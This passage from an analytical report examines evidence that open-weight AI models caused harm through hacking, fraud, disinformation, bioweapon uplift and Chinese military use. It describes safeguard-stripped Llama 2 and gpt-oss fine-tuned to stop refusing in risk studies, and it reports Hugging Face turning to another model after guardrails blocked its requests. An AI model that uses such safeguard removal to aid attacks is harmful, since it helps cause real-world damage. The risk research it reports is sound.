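It is unclear from public accounts whether DeepSeek ran on the ARTEX attackers' own machines or on a provider's servers. If a provider hosted it, publishing the weights did not put the attackers beyond control. CrowdStrike's reference to DeepSeek "and another commercial LLM" suggests a paid service but does not settle the matter. Greig reported that Amazon found hackers using ARTEX to steal access keys for AI models and using the stolen keys to power further thefts. Those models were hosted, but Greig does not name them.

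Hackers may also be starting to run models locally. The South Korean security company Genians found several signs that Kimsuky, a North Korean state hacking group, had used or experimented with local language models. A model that a group runs locally is open-weight unless the group has stolen a closed one. Genians did not connect the local models to a particular breach.

Open weights could contribute to these attacks even when a provider hosts the model. Any company may sell access to a published model, and that competition probably helps keep prices low. If one host bans a hacker, another may accept them. Nobody has measured how much either effect added to the attacks of 2026.

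### Old weaknesses, cheaper attacks

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but it said in a November post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, that none of the weaknesses being exploited were new. The tools the AI agents ran also gave "no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker could already obtain. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

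Advocates of open models can fairly use this as evidence that AI has not given hackers a new kind of weapon. But the NCSC also credited the agentic frameworks with "an uplift in capability". The frameworks work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run on a large scale. They can find in minutes a forgotten password or key that might have gone unnoticed for years. An organisation with poor security was always at risk, but the risk is greater if many more attackers can afford to look for its mistakes. Meta also left this out of its argument about phishing.

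The NCSC attributed much of the fall in attackers' costs to the frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell illicit access to hosted models, which lets attackers avoid the price and controls of closed services. Without open models, some attackers would presumably have bought that access instead. Others would have paid more, had requests refused or lost their accounts, but there isn't enough evidence to estimate how many.

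### Would an open Mythos have been "fine"?

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who often writes about open models, argued in the autumn of 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Claude Mythos in April. He expected a clear increase in incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden leap in danger. His evidence was GLM-5.3, which he considered to have reached the same threshold of ability. Its weights had been available for more than a month, and he saw little public sign that much had changed.

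A rush of critical software flaws then came to light in October. On 30 October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he still largely stood by the argument but was "nervous about it". He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability. He still disagreed with warnings of disaster, and distinguished between technology companies having to work extra hard and public infrastructure failing.

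None of the ARTEX cases meets that threshold on current evidence. But the lack of serious harm since GLM-5.3's release is weak evidence of what would have happened if Mythos's weights had become public in April. Defenders had months between the two models to prepare for that level of capability, and some had access to the most capable closed systems. AISI says this preparation time is one reason the gap between open and closed models matters. An accidental release of Mythos would have removed it.

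A month without obvious damage was also too short a test, because victims often disclose attacks late. The Commission waited four weeks to confirm its breach, by which time Lambert had published his second essay. His prediction that attacks would accelerate has proved more accurate than his impression that little had changed.

Lambert also thinks open models help balance attackers and defenders, and some evidence supports this. Axios reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after the guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests for help. Z.ai said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 software flaws, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity, and offered to scan open-source projects for more.

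Defenders may still be slower to benefit. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Finding a flaw also protects nobody until maintainers fix it and users install the fix. ARTEX typically exploits publicly known flaws that its victims have not yet patched.

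## Has harm from fraud, disinformation, biological weapons or military use been traced to open models?

Some of the hackers who used ARTEX left systems exposed on the internet, where investigators could see which models the hackers had connected. Fraudsters seldom leave such evidence, and a victim who hears a voice on the phone or reads a message can't tell what software produced it.

### Fraud and cloned voices

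AI-assisted fraud already worried the NTIA in 2024, and it is now common enough that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) gave it a separate section for the first time in its report on 2025. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports 22,364 AI-related complaints and nearly $893 million in losses. PPC Land reports just over a million complaints of all kinds, with losses of $20.877 billion, so AI featured in about 2% of the complaints and 4% of the losses.

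The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Fraudsters may use AI more in investment schemes, the costliest type of crime IC3 recorded, with losses of $8.6 billion, so the difference doesn't establish that AI makes a scam more lucrative. Older adults lost $352 million of the AI-related total, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. Some of these scams used cloned voices in calls that claimed a relative was in trouble.

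The $893 million covers only complaints that mention AI. The true figure is probably higher, because many victims report nothing and others do not realize that a voice was cloned. Some victims may also wrongly blame AI for an ordinary scam. None of these totals separates open models from closed ones.

In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary election. The man who made the recording said he had used ElevenLabs, a commercial voice-cloning service. Fraudsters also use voice cloning to trick families out of money. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with deepfaked colleagues. Public accounts describe how that fraud worked but don't name the software.

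Police normally need a fraudster's computer or a provider's records to learn which model the fraudster used. They often have neither, especially when the fraudster is in another country. Their first concern is usually to trace the money, and a prosecutor can prove fraud without identifying the model. If the fraudster ran an open model locally, there are no provider's records. Investigators are therefore least likely to trace fraud that uses open models, so the shortage of traced cases is weak evidence that such fraud is rare. The shortage is not evidence that such fraud is common either, and the Biden call shows that a commercial service was good enough to make a convincing fake.

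### Disinformation after GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019 but withheld the full version. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse or fake posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing. OpenAI was not sure that withholding the full model was right, and it knew that other researchers could build a similar one. It hoped to give them and the public more time to discuss the consequences.

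OpenAI first published a much smaller version of GPT-2, then larger ones, and finally the full model in November. By then it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some discussion of GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. In a Cornell University survey, people gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next-largest version, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had also fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, which showed that extremists could do this but not that any had.

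Some outsiders thought OpenAI had overstated the danger. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, said the organisation wanted to set a precedent for handling riskier research later.

The GPT-2 episode is weak evidence about later models. OpenAI's finding mostly concerned the smaller versions, because the full one was not yet public. GPT-2 was also unreliable. It usually took a few tries to produce a good passage, and even on familiar subjects only about half of the results were reasonable. Sometimes it described fires burning under water. A propagandist would have had to discard so much of its writing that paying a person might have been easier. A more reliable model removes that obstacle, so the harmless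 release of GPT-2 cannot show what would happen with a more useful model. OpenAI wrote in August 2019 that the problems of large models would grow over time, and in November it said that misuse would become more likely as their writing became more reliable and coherent.

At least one influence operation has used an open model. In September 2025 the security company Recorded Future reported that CopyCop, a Russia-linked network of fake news websites, was generating articles with uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3. The network ran the models itself, so no provider could cut off its access. OpenAI had predicted six years earlier that language models would be used to generate misleading news articles.

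CopyCop's campaign has been traced to open models, but how much harm it did is harder to establish. The large number of fake articles is not evidence that many people read them, let alone believed them or voted differently. The network could also have hired writers or bought access to another model, so how much open models added to its effect on the public is unknown.

### Biological weapons

Most of the evidence on biological weapons comes from experiments on whether models would help an attacker. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) asked 17 people to pose as bioterrorists and find out how to obtain a historical pandemic virus, using two versions of Meta's open model Llama 2. The standard version almost always refused openly malicious requests, while a version altered to remove its safeguards nearly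 always tried to answer them. Nobody found enough information to obtain the virus in the one to three hours available, but one participant came very close.

The authors predicted that releasing more capable models would spread the ability to acquire such weapons, however good the original safeguards were. Their experiment supports the claim about safeguards, but it could not measure how much the model added because no group attempted the task with the internet alone. They also acknowledged that enough information was already available online and in scientific papers.

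In a trial at the research organisation RAND, 15 teams had seven weeks to plan an imaginary biological attack (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*). Four teams had only the internet, as a comparison, while 11 also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Experts scored the plans and found no statistically significant difference in viability between the two groups.

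With only four teams in the comparison group, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. Mouton and colleagues thought that differences between the teams' members probably mattered more than access to a model. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes the conclusion drawn from the trial that language models "do not increase the risk" of an attack by a non-state group, which is a stronger claim than the result supports. RAND also did not name the two models, so the trial provides little evidence about open-weight models in particular.

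A year later, another RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), came to nearly the opposite conclusion. It argued from examples that models could already guide a motivated user towards developing a biological weapon. The two papers disagree partly because they measured different things. People may fail to turn a model's good guidance into a better plan, and a good plan may still fail in the laboratory.

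The largest public trial of laboratory work tested that last step. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to carry out tasks that modelled part of the process of making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

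The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks and generally got further before failing. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with plausible values from 0.74 (a reduction) to 2.62. Because so few people finished, the trial is better evidence against a large effect than against a modest one.

It also tested closed models from the summer of 2025, and open models are now more capable than those were. CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models tested, though CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate. The reassuring laboratory result therefore does not cover the best open models now available.

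Developers have begun to test their own open models before release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned its open model, gpt-oss, to stop refusing requests and to perform as well as possible on biological tasks. The researchers had in mind a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing. The fine-tuned model did worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company considered below its threshold for high risk. It did slightly better than existing open models on some tests, and the researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological risk.

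This test is more demanding than checking whether a model refuses harmful requests, because it assumes that somebody will remove the safeguards. OpenAI did not give the rival open models the same training, so the comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. The tests measured the model's answers, and nobody tried to use those answers in a laboratory. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the results, which informed its decision to release the model.

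The newest trial compares two open models. Reflection AI, which develops open models, published it in November in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Twenty people without a scientific education spent five hours planning how to recreate a dangerous virus. Ten used an early version of Reflection's model, Beam, and ten used Moonshot's Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam group and eight of the Kimi group scored zero. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but one person's score of 56 accounted for about 85% of the Kimi group's points.

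Reflection AI said the difference was not statistically significant and concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial cannot support that conclusion because it had no group without a model. Even a proper comparison with Kimi K3 would show only whether Beam was more dangerous than a model already available, and such comparisons can miss a gradual rise in risk from one model to the next.

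These experiments also leave out organised groups, which might benefit most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, argues that lone novices are still limited by their lack of practical skill, while a group can pool its skills and equipment and make more use of the same information. The review also advises against comparing results directly across studies, since they range from written tests to laboratory work.

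None of these studies reports a real attack. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, treats the first major terrorist attack with AI as a future event. That does not rule out smaller or failed attempts, which the authorities may have reasons to keep secret.

The absence of a major attack is also weak evidence that open models haven't raised the risk, because such attacks would be rare either way. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophic biological attack is 1% a year without open models and 2% a year with them. Three years would pass without an attack 97% of the time at the lower risk and 94% of the time at the higher one, so three years without an attack would barely help distinguish between them. Yet if such an attack killed a million people, the extra percentage point would mean an average of 10,000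 more deaths a year.

This arithmetic does not prove that open models have raised the risk, since quiet years are almost as likely whether or not they have. Past years are also a poor guide because the open models available for most of that time were weaker than today's. Evidence about what current models add has to come from better trials, especially ones that include people with some training.

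### Military use of Llama and DeepSeek

Chinese military researchers' use of open models can be traced because they published their work. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, a Reuters investigation (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), described a paper by six researchers from three institutions, two of which belonged to the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers had adapted a Llama 2 model into ChatBIT, a tool meant to gather and process intelligence and support operational decisions. Another paper, by two researchers at a state aviation company, described using Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic warfare.

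It is certain which model the researchers used, but much less clear what they achieved with it. They fine-tuned ChatBIT on only 100,000 records of military dialogue, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean". They reported that ChatBIT beat some other models, but did not explain how they had measured performance or say whether anyone had put it into service.

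Meta replied that the PLA's use was unauthorised. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had little means of enforcing the ban. Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024) carries a fuller version of the reply, in which Meta also called the role of a "single, and outdated" American model irrelevant, given how much China was already investing in AI. This argument about marginal risk is reasonable if the PLA could have built or bought something equally good.

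The same month, Meta opened Llama to American agencies and contractors working on defence and national security. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) gave planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities as example uses. Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, did not mention the Reuters report, and the timing alone does not show that Meta was responding to it. Meta's *Accelerating AI Adoption Across the Federal Government* (2025) announced an arrangement to make the models more accessible to every federal department. Meta evidently did not regard military use as a harm in itself but objected to which military was using the model.

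Evidence of Chinese military interest in open models has since grown, but most of it concerns Chinese models. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* judged in 2025 that the foreign models used in Chinese military intelligence very likely included Meta's. But a Reuters review, published in The Jerusalem Post in October 2025, found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models, and reported that defence companies had won contracts to develop AI tools for the armed forces.

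The requests go well beyond office work. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick found one request for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles and another for a model to use with propaganda and "psychological attack" systems. They concluded that the PLA was already deploying such models, but acknowledged that public procurement documents do not allow comprehensive claims about what it has adopted.

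A request also doesn't prove that anyone built the system or that it worked. The most concrete example in the Reuters review is a military vehicle that state-owned Norinco unveiled in February 2025. It runs on DeepSeek and can drive itself on support missions. Reuters could not confirm that all the other products existed, and the extent of deployment is a state secret. None of these reports identifies an operation in which a system based on an open model injured anyone or changed the result.

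Some critics would count a stronger Chinese military as a harm even if it never fights, because it could weaken deterrence or give China an advantage in a crisis. That is a legitimate concern, but the papers and tenders show only an intention to use open models and some development work. They don't show how much stronger the models have made the PLA.

It is also doubtful that the Chinese army's use of DeepSeek depended on open weights, since China's government could probably obtain a Chinese company's model for its army even if the company had never published the weights. Llama is a better example of access that depended on open release, since Meta's terms barred the PLA from using it. The army's apparent turn to Chinese models suggests that any advantage it gained from Llama was temporary.
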